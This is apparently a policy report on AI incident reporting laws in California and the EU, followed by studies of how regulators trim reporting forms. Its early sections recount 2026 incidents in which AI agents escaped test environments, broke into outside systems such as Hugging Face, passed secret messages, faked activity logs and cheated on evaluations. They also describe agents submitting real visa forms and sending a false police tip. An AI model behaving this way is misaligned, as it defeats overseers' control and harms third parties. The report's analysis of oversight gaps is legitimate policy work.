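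GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, has the fullest list of proposed changes. Kara would require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would cover the harmless failures that both states dropped, and probably deception during tests designed to provoke it. Kara also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, requiring plans to fix what failed, and having independent investigators examine the most serious cases. Those investigations would begin after an incident, so they would not replace the routine audits that legislators removed in both states.

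For now, officials depend on voluntary reports for much of this information. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. OpenAI told EU authorities about a breach by its agents that California officials said fell below their state's reporting threshold. A company that volunteers a report chooses which facts to include and can stop reporting at any time.

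## Which AI incidents of 2026 did the reporting rules miss?

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from several companies got into outside computer systems without permission, in several cases while the companies were testing the agents. California's SB 53 was in force all year, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that none of these break-ins clearly met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, as does New York's. The Illinois law uses essentially the same definition as California's, so similar break-ins may go unreported there too.

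### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents running on its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a test environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

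Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, so only the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer, could have applied.

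Arnold and Llerena (2026) analysed that clause in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by taking its test with stolen answers, but nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide it. The exclusion for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to bring out hacking skill rather than deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the law's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

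The evidence of deception grew stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their findings. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the messages, and 700 joined the attack. Snow had given the state's view about two weeks before the findings were published. A company must report deception only if it knows that deception occurred, but in this case outside investigators uncovered much of the evidence.

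The state did not change its position. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every hack involving an AI company. The spokesperson described the law fairly, but spoke as if the company were the victim of an ordinary hack, when in this case its own models carried out the attack.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. It might have, since it listed autonomous behaviour as a trigger for reporting. But OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

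A compulsory report might not have told officials much, because OpenAI's public statements already went beyond California's four fields. Arnold and Llerena list what was still missing, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. The last question turned out to matter, because OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

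### Was the breach reportable in the EU?

OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

The doubt comes from the act's definition of a serious incident. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention hacking. Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. The Code of Practice also requires its signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, and act legal includes cyberattacks in that category.

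A company that accepts the Commission's reading would therefore report a case like Hugging Face, but one that rejects it could argue that taking test answers from a server does not seriously harm property. That argument would be stronger if an agent broke in but took and changed nothing. Lawyers also disagree about whether the act covers these tests at all, since some think its research exemption applies to them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

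### Other incidents and who disclosed them

The table includes cases involving Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini. The last column gives the most likely reason a company could say it had no duty to report.

| Event | Who disclosed it | Duty that might apply | Condition that probably excluded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | SB 53 | No injury, and no clear rise in catastrophic risk |
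| The same | OpenAI, to the AI Office | EU AI Act | Disputed |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website (May) | Reuters, in September | SB 53, EU AI Act | No injury; the EU definition doesn't mention hacking |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal (June) | OpenAI, to the Australian government | SB 53 | No known injury or qualifying deception |
| Claude models break into three companies' systems during tests | Anthropic | SB 53, EU AI Act | Same as for the German website |
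| Gemini breaks into three companies' systems during an outside lab's test | Google, after a newspaper asked | SB 53, EU AI Act | Same as for the German website |
| A Claude model sends the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications (May and August) | Anthropic, to the government | SB 53 | No injury or qualifying deception |
| A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip (July) | Anthropic | SB 53 | It misled the police, not its developer |

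According to Hoefer, the model in the visa case was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications. One such form is trivial, but in both this case and the Hugging Face breach, a model left its test environment to finish a task.

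The Australian breach is more troubling because of the delay in reporting it. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the breach happened in June and the government did not hear of it until September. Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

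A wider trigger in California would not have solved that problem. SB 53 would have given OpenAI 15 days from discovery to report, about half the time it took, but the report would have gone to California's emergency office rather than to Australia. A reporting deadline also doesn't shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false police tip, then told the police within weeks, in early October.

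Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar events there have been. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October. The two figures may rest on different definitions, but they suggest most such events had not become public. SB 53 doesn't require nil reports, so when a developer files nothing, officials can't tell whether it had nothing to report or failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

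### Do investors find out?

Listed companies also report to investors through securities filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how often AI incidents appear in those filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies that had built or used the systems involved. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

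| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A directly related legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The seven substantive disclosures mostly followed large losses or formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi business, Cruise.

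Chincholikar and Chawla registered their design in advance, had a second person check the company matching without seeing the first results, and reran the analysis with other time windows and samples. The share of incidents without substantive disclosure stayed between 92.5% and 99%. Some of the newest incidents did not yet have a full 12 months of filings, but leaving them out made almost no difference.

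The results don't show that any company broke the law. Securities rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, and an AI failure that badly hurts one person may not affect the finances of a company as large as Alphabet or Meta, which together account for 167 of the 307 incidents. The five companies with the most incidents made substantive disclosures in about three of 254 cases, and the other 16 companies did so in about four of 53. This is consistent with materiality depending on a company's size, but seven disclosures are too few to establish that or to test whether companies disclose severe incidents more often. Two of the 42 severe incidents led to a substantive disclosure.

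The sample leaves out most incidents because the researchers could not match them to a listed US company. It excludes 243 that involved private companies, 398 whose database entries named no identifiable firm and 400 whose companies the researchers could not confidently identify. The database also misses failures that never became public. Securities filings would be an even poorer source for the 2026 break-ins, since they cover only listed companies and Anthropic was still preparing to go public in October.

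### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a September brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara argues that the Hugging Face case exposed gaps in both the Californian and the European rules. The EU received a report, but its rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The table lists Kara's seven recommendations with events from 2026 that show what each would address.

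| Recommendation | Related event |
|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses compulsory | An unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | An unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack during an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI set the limits of the METR and Redwood investigation |
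| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Agents faked parts of their activity logs |
| Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own admission about lost control |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into outside systems during tests |

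The year's events most strongly support the second recommendation, which would probably add little work per incident. Arnold and Llerena, like Narayan, expect internal models to be more capable and less restricted than public ones, especially during tests.

Preserving data is also hard to replace with anything else, because an investigator cannot recover a log that nobody kept.

Independent investigations conflict with safe harbours because an investigation produces a detailed account of what a company did wrong, and a safe harbour limits how courts or regulators may use that account. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed legal protection for information that companies report. It also proposed a deposit for a voluntary scheme, which developers would get back in stages if they took part in good faith. The deposit would give them a reason to report even when the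 law does not require it, but it would have to be very large to influence a company like OpenAI.

### The case for narrow triggers

In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, near misses outnumbered cases of serious harm by more than 80 to one. The ratio could be even higher for AI agents. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". If each attempt counted as a near miss, one round of testing might generate hundreds of reports, and an official could easily overlook an important one.

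Companies would file far fewer reports if only an actual loss of control triggered one. If OpenAI had to report 80 such events and spent 20 hours on each, it would need 1,600 hours, a little less than one employee's working year. Twenty hours is the highest figure that Auto Innovators suggested for a crash report. A complex break-in would take far longer to investigate, but a responsible company would have to do most of that work anyway. NHTSA decided against including near misses in crash reports because of the burden, but didn't estimate it. An estimate matters even more for AI incidents, because the burden depends so heavily on which events must be reported.

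False alarms are harder to deal with. An agent that opens the wrong web page and one that breaks into a government database have both done something nobody asked for. A form that doesn't separate the two would fill up with reports of minor mistakes, but requiring the company to judge how dangerous each event was would repeat the problem with California's deception clause. A better trigger would use facts a company can check quickly, such as whether an agent left its test environment or entered someone else's system. Both facts were clear in the Hugging Face case long before anyone knew whether the agents had been deceptive.

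Legal exposure gives companies their strongest reason to resist reporting. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer-crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. But a candid report could still help prove other claims. California already argues in its complaint that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. A company that had sent officials a frank account in May would have supplied some of the evidence for such a claim.

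Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a short notice for many kinds of event and a detailed account only for the worst. Companies could send the details after containing the incident, report less urgent events periodically, and combine or anonymise some reports. This would answer the objection about volume fairly well. It would do less to address concerns about lawsuits, since even a short notice shows when a company knew about an incident. The state would also need staff to sort the notices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, lists the sorting of incident information among the choices California must make early. It also says the state must make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

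### What officials have asked for since September

California has turned to its general investigative powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* on 2 October. Bonta sued in November, claiming that poor safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. If the allegations are right, officials had to go to court for information that a reporting duty might have given them within weeks.

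In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The federal government has asked for more than any state law requires. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. No federal statute clearly requires such reports, so the demand may depend on companies' cooperation.

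Three federal agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity then published voluntary guidance that defines incidents much more broadly than California does. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also define near misses and set up channels for sharing both kinds of event with them. They ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and find the root cause before restarting a system.

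The Hugging Face breach clearly fits this definition, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident too. The definition leaves out cases where an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, though the task force's broader demand covers those. Companies must still decide which actions are "significant", and they can ignore the guidance without penalty.

The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta, and by mid-October it was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. They may also produce the first official ruling on whether developers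 in the EU must report a break-in that injures nobody.

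## How do complaints about burden change a reporting form?

Companies can object to a reporting form while officials are drafting it, when its approval comes up for renewal, or after lawmakers have adopted a reporting duty but before it applies. They can also write to politicians at any time. The timing determines what evidence is available, because until a form is in use, nobody can check whether it takes as long to complete as companies fear or whether officials would read the answers.

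### Where complaints enter

Comments on a draft can have a large effect because officials have no experience of their own to compare them with. NHTSA had no better data in 2021, so it used hours suggested by trade associations in its burden estimate for crash reports.

The European Commission collected evidence for its digital simplification package from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and published its proposal five weeks later. Niestadt describes the consultations as "quite brief". Business groups asked for later start dates for the high-risk rules, and campaign groups disputed the need for a delay. Small and medium-sized companies mostly wanted guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law, and officials can provide those without removing any fields from a reporting form.

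A renewal gives officials a record to consult. When NHTSA renewed its crash-report form in 2026, it rejected requests to shorten or extend the reporting duties. It had made its cuts a year earlier through an amendment, which it could issue at any time.

Amendments made before a law applies are the hardest to judge, because there are no completed reports yet. The EU's changes to the AI Act and New York's changes to the RAISE Act are both examples.

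Lobbying outside formal procedures can set the agenda for the formal stages. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members represent more than 56,000 businesses, published detailed recommendations for simplifying the AI Act in June 2025, three months before the Commission asked for evidence. Niestadt reports that civil society organisations also sent a public letter shortly before the proposal appeared, and another in February 2026 asking legislators to restore registration for exempt systems.

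### What industry asked for in the EU

The Commission's proposal already included several changes that industry wanted, such as ending registration for systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) asked for much more. The table compares its main requests on documents and oversight with the final regulation.

| Request | Result in July 2026 |
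|---|---|
| Fixed start dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Granted |
| No compulsory template for monitoring plans | Granted, with a voluntary template to follow |
| Replace fundamental-rights assessments with data-protection assessments | Reduced: one may refer to the other |
| Apply AI rules to all regulated products through those products' own laws | Reduced: machinery only |
| Abolish the EU register and the national registers | Refused, but exempt systems have two fewer fields |
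| Remove the detailed description of monitoring from the technical file | Refused |
| End authorities' access to source code | Refused |
| Send AI incident reports through the planned single portal for cyber incidents | Not included |

Other industry groups wanted some of the same changes but disagreed about timing. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, also asked for fixed dates. SME United, which represents smaller businesses, wanted the dates to depend on when standards and guidance were ready. Connect Europe and GSMA, two telecoms associations, supported ending registration for exempt systems and asked for the rules to start a full year after standards were published. The legislators chose fixed dates, so a small company could still have to comply before the guidance it needs is available.

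DIGITALEUROPE opposed the register partly on security grounds, arguing that a central database of sensitive AI uses would attract attackers and that separate national databases for critical infrastructure would have uneven protection. The first argument is weak for most entries, which are public by design, so an attacker would gain little by breaking in. It is stronger for the restricted section on policing and migration, but the association wanted to abolish the whole register rather than improve the security of that section.

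Its objection to two overlapping assessments was better founded. An organisation that uses a high-risk system may have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and, separately, its effects on data protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing noted that the Commission's proposal did not remove the fundamental-rights assessment, although some had hoped it would. The European Parliament and Council kept that assessment but let organisations refer to, or copy, relevant parts of the data-protection assessment. This saves organisations from writing the same answer twice, and officials lose little information as long as both documents are available to them.

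The industry group DIGITALEUROPE opposed access to source code, arguing that it created security and intellectual-property risks and added little to existing documents and audits. The regulation nevertheless kept the power to access source code and expressly lets the AI Office use it for the systems it supervises.

DIGITALEUROPE also objected to the legislative procedure. It wanted a separate, fast law to postpone the high-risk rules, followed by a slower debate on their content. Because the Commission had put both in one proposal, legislators had to finish before August 2026 or let the original start date pass. The association feared that this deadline would prevent deeper cuts. The deadline probably did, but it also left little time to defend individual fields.

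### Who defended the register

The EU's data protection authorities objected early to ending registration for exempt systems. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They supported the proposal's general aim but argued, according to Taylor Wessing, that ending registration for these systems would undermine accountability and public trust. Niestadt reports that the consumer organisation BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors also wanted to keep registration.

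The Cypriot presidency of the Council of the European Union circulated a compromise that restored the duty to register but removed the summary of why the provider considers its system exempt and the list of countries where the system is available. Governments had from 18 to 26 February to comment. The Council's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their responses.

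| Government | Position on exempt systems |
|---|---|
| Sweden | End registration, and the duty to document the assessment too |
| France | Return to the Commission's proposal |
| Estonia | Use a simplified entry with only the application and a brief description |
| Ireland | Accept a shorter entry, but keep the information on countries |
| Austria | Reconsider deleting the summary of reasons |
| Germany | Keep registration; sceptical about deleting either field |
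| Italy | Keep both fields, with a possible concession on countries |

Italy gave the most practical defence of the summary, saying its officials would use it to decide whether to investigate a provider's classification and which cases to take first. They considered the remaining field, which names the exemption claimed, insufficient even for a preliminary evaluation. Italy also defended the list of countries as a way to spot cross-border problems, but said it could accept losing the list for systems considered not high-risk. The form covers only those systems, so Italy had in effect accepted the list's removal.

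Germany pointed out that a provider must assess its system anyway, so registering the result usually takes little extra effort. It was also exploring how its authorities could use AI for market surveillance, and a database would help with that.

France complained about the burden of documenting every assessment, but it wanted to restore the Commission's proposal, which would have kept that duty and removed only registration. Sweden's request would have removed both the documentation and registration requirements.

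Austria warned that deleting the summary might lead authorities to send companies more requests. The Commission staff's estimate for the original entry works out at about 17 minutes per item. By a rough calculation, if a company took two hours to answer a request, the time saved by deleting the summary would be used up once authorities questioned one provider in seven. The two hours are an assumption, but neither the presidency's text nor the governments' comments on the two fields estimate how long the fields would take to complete.

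The Council adopted its position on 13 March, 15 days after the comments were due. Five days later, two committees of the European Parliament also backed a simplified entry, by 101 votes to nine with eight abstentions. The final law omitted both fields, and the presidency's explanation that simplification would "strike a better balance" remained almost unchanged.

Governments that wanted no entry at all and those that wanted one appear to have compromised to save the register, deleting the two fields and keeping most of the entry. Outsiders had little chance to defend the fields at this stage, because the Council marked the comments as intended for "a specific community of recipients". The data protection authorities had already given their opinion, but on a proposal to abolish the entire entry.

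Negotiators reached a deal in May. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that BEUC thought the deal weakened key protections, while CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy law requires the California Privacy Protection Agency to make businesses regularly submit risk assessments if their use of personal information poses a significant risk. The agency had to decide how much of each assessment a business should send, and its November 2024 draft would have required a short version of every one. After public comments, the agency replaced this in May 2025 with one summary covering all of a business's assessments. The final rules took effect in January 2026.

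| | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Activity that required the assessment | Named for each assessment | Number of assessments for each type of activity |
| Purpose of the activity | Plain-language explanation | Not submitted |
| Personal information used | Listed for each assessment | Listed for all assessments together |
| Safeguards | Plain-language explanation | Not submitted |
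| Full assessment | Within ten business days of a request | Within 30 days of a request |

Suppose a retailer assesses 12 activities, three of which use software to make decisions about job applicants or staff. Under the draft, officials would have received three short explanations of what the software was for and how the retailer limited the risks. Under the final rules, they learn that there were three such assessments. They can still demand the full documents, but they must choose which companies to ask without seeing the explanations, much like EU officials looking for doubtful exemptions.

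The agency also narrowed the rules on automated decisions to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Its staff estimated that complying with those rules would cost businesses $143 million in the first year, down from $834 million under the draft, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. These figures concern duties such as telling people about automated decisions and letting them opt out, so they don't measure how much a business saves by sending a count instead of short explanations. That saving is probably small, because the business still has to write the full assessment.

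Some of the pressure came from outside the consultation. In April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency in a letter that the rules could impose substantial costs on the state's technology industry. The agency published its narrower text a few weeks later. Business groups had made similar objections in their formal comments, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to the change.

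The first summaries are due in April 2028. As in the EU, officials cut the form before they had received a single completed one.

### The US government's list of its own AI systems

Federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI, with exceptions for classified and other sensitive uses. President Trump introduced this requirement in a December 2020 executive order. The form grew in this case, where the organisations filling it in are part of the government.

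The early inventories asked mainly for basic facts, such as what a system did, which office used it and whether it was still in development. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had together listed about 1,200 current and planned AI uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information for every use, and the other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, including missing entries for the stage of development.

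In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asked for much more information despite the form's poor completion rate. The new questions covered the expected benefits, the use of personal data, the contractor and whether the system affected people's rights or safety. For systems that did, agencies also had to answer questions about testing in real conditions, monitoring, independent review and whether people could appeal.

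In March 2024, OMB told agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for AI systems affecting rights or safety, and their inventory answers let it check whether they had done so. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses that year, which gave the public a much longer list to examine but doesn't show that the individual entries were more complete.

The Trump administration also kept the annual inventory when it replaced the 2024 policy in April 2025 with one meant to speed up the use of AI and reduce bureaucracy. The new policy combined the categories for rights and safety into a single category of "high-impact" uses.

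### Do concentrated costs explain the cuts?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little to gain. By this argument, companies will lobby against a field on a reporting form while the patients, workers or customers who might benefit from it stay silent.

The California case fits fairly well. The costs fell on identifiable businesses, while job applicants had little reason to follow a dispute over summaries sent to a state agency. The federal inventories fit too, since agencies have no trade association to campaign against OMB's questions. But OMB can instruct agencies without their agreement, which may matter more.

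In the EU, consumers, doctors and campaigners did organise, and they helped to save the register. Whether a system would appear in a public list at all was an easy issue to explain. The two fields were a much smaller issue, and the governments that defended them spoke partly for the officials who would have used them.

Those fields also cost each company only about €22, too little for any business to pay a lobbyist to remove them. Companies and their allies attacked the whole reporting duty, and the compromise removed the fields. A field can therefore be removed even if nobody has complained about it specifically.

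The theory also predicts that information duties will grow when companies want the information themselves. The same EU regulation contains a possible example. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be made high-risk. Although the regulation was meant to simplify the rules, it added detail to this duty by specifying that cooperation includes sharing technical documentation and telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant.

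### Does counting only the hours explain them?

If regulators count only the cost of a form, any cut looks like pure gain, as ending registration did in the Commission's figures.

The legislators rejected that cut despite the estimate, then removed two fields whose costs they had not estimated. The figures may have helped put registration on the agenda, but they didn't determine the result. Germany even cited the low cost of registration as a reason to keep it.

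California's economic assessment of its whole package, which also included cybersecurity audits, put a dollar value on the cybercrime that businesses would avoid, but not on what officials would learn from risk assessments. California kept the audits in a phased form but dropped the short explanations. One case can't establish that the dollar figure saved the audits, but a benefit is harder to overlook when officials have estimated it.

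NHTSA's refusal to collect reports of near misses fits the explanation better, since the agency weighed neither the hours the reports would take nor their value. But it kept the driver-assistance reports because investigators had used them, so past use can keep a reporting requirement in place even if nobody has estimated the value of the information.

### Do regulators cut what they never used?

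This is the most favourable explanation for the regulators, and it fits some of NHTSA's cuts, such as the end of duplicate crash reports.

It cannot explain the EU or California cuts, because neither form had been used before it was cut. Italy had also described exactly how its officials would use the summary of reasons. When federal agencies left fields in the AI inventories blank, OMB responded by adding questions connected to a policy it wanted to enforce.

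Even when a form is already in use, the fact that officials have never used a field is weak evidence that it is worthless. They may not have had enough staff to analyse the data, or the event the field was meant to reveal may not have happened yet. The separate software version field on NHTSA's form, for example, had only two years to prove useful.

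## How can a regulator test whether a field is worth keeping?

Regulators can use two older US reporting systems to estimate what information a shorter form leaves out. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let thousands of industrial sites stop giving figures for some of their toxic chemicals, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept millions of reports on medical devices out of its public database until 2019.

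### Toxic chemicals, 2006–2009

After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required certain US industrial sites to report how much of each listed chemical they release every year. EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. A site normally files a long form with quantities for each chemical. For small amounts it can file a short form, which names the chemical but gives no quantities. In 2006 EPA raised the limit for the short form from 500 to 5,000 pounds of waste a year, of which the site could release up to 2,000 into the environment. EPA also allowed the short form for persistent poisons such as lead for the first time, but only if the site released none.

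EPA estimated that the change would affect less than 1% of the pounds released nationwide. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) applied the new limits to the reports for 2005 and examined the effects below the national level. The results below come from GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007).

| Measure | Detailed figures that could disappear |
|---|---|
| Pounds released (EPA's estimate) | 0.14% |
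| Long forms | 22,200, or 28% |
| Sites that could stop giving any quantities | 3,565 |
| Counties losing figures on at least one chemical | More than 1,700 |
| Counties losing figures on every chemical | 64 |

The percentages differ so much because a few large sites release most of the pounds, while many small ones file most of the forms. A fuel storage site in Los Angeles County reported releasing 13 chemicals into the air, including benzene. It released less than 2,000 pounds of each, so it could have stopped reporting quantities for all 13.

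These are maximum losses. Under the old limit, companies had used the short form for only 54% of the reports that seemed eligible, partly because some wanted to show off their progress and others had to file long forms for other chemicals anyway. At that rate, about 12,000 long forms, or 15%, would have disappeared.

The change also threatened the consistency of the data over time. EPA enters a short form in its database as the midpoint of the permitted range, and the change raised that midpoint from 250 pounds to 1,000. A plant that released 600 pounds every year would appear to have increased its releases by two thirds when it switched forms, and one that released 1,900 pounds would appear to have nearly halved them. EPA's Science Advisory Board warned that researchers would no longer be able to compare releases over time or between plants.

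Some communities stood to lose more information than others. A Duke University study, *Environmental Justice Implications of Reduced Reporting Requirements of the Toxics Release Inventory* (2008), examined the population within a kilometre of each site. Minorities made up 53% of residents near sites that could stop reporting all quantities, compared with 47% near sites whose reporting would not change. Poverty rates differed less, at 19.5% and 18.6%, and New England showed no gap for minorities at that distance. EPA had concluded that the rule reducing the requirements would not disproportionately affect minority or poor communities.

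In return, EPA expected companies to save about $6 million a year, or 3% of the hours they spent on the inventory. The saving was probably small because a company still had to calculate its releases to find out whether it could use the short form. It may also have been overstated. OMB had raised EPA's estimate for one common type of report from 14.5 hours to 25.2, based on a 1998 survey of 18 respondents. OMB disputed GAO's description of its role. Adding 116 newer observations would have lowered the average to 12.5 hours. OMB's increase and two similar ones accounted for about 78% of the projected saving, and without them companies would have saved about $1.3 million. A separate engineering analysis of each item on the form implied a saving of about $4.5 million. EPA did not estimate what the lost information was worth.

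Congress cancelled the change in March 2009, largely because of this analysis, according to GAO. EPA restored the old limits that April.

The 28% figure can't be applied to AI, because an industrial site above the reporting threshold files every year, whereas most AI reports follow an incident. But regulators can use GAO's method of applying the new rule to old reports and counting the losses by place and company as well as in total. NHTSA could have done this for several of its 2025 cuts to crash reports, but the EU could not have done it for the register of exempt systems, because it cut the fields before there were any entries. Officials could also check who loses information, as the Duke study did. In the triage example, a higher injury threshold would look neutral but would mostly hide harm to older patients.

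### Medical-device reports outside the public database

The FDA's programme began as a way to save officials' reading time. After scandals over unreported device problems led to criminal penalties, about 15 reviewers were receiving thousands of reports a month. Larry Kessler, a former official who helped design the programme, called reading near-identical reports one by one "mind-numbing" in KFF Health News' March 2019 investigation, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. The FDA let manufacturers apply for an exemption for well-known problems with a particular device, which allowed them to send a spreadsheet every few months instead of individual reports. The spreadsheets did not have to go into the public database, though deaths still had to be reported there.

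Shuren, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, counted 108 exemptions since 1997 and defended the FDA's summary reporting programme as a way to free officials to look for new and poorly understood risks. The FDA said in 1997 that the programme would eliminate about 50,000 individual reports a year, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events*, but in 2017 manufacturers reported 481,000 events through it.

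In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, while the FDA received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the programme. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because companies filed many public reports under "staples" instead. KFF Health News reported in *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* that, with both names included, the programme accounted for more than 56,000 of nearly 110,000 reports from 2011 to 2018. About half the reports were therefore not public, and a surgeon who searched under the wrong product name would have missed most of the rest.

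The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the database after a stapler locked during an operation, and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

Public counts became misleading in other ways too. Medtronic, a large manufacturer, publicly reported 1,000 staple injuries or malfunctions in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. A reader who didn't know about the exemption would have thought the product was rapidly getting worse. Under a related exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, a manufacturer of pelvic mesh could file one public "injury" report for up to 1,175 patients, listed in an attached spreadsheet that only the FDA could see.

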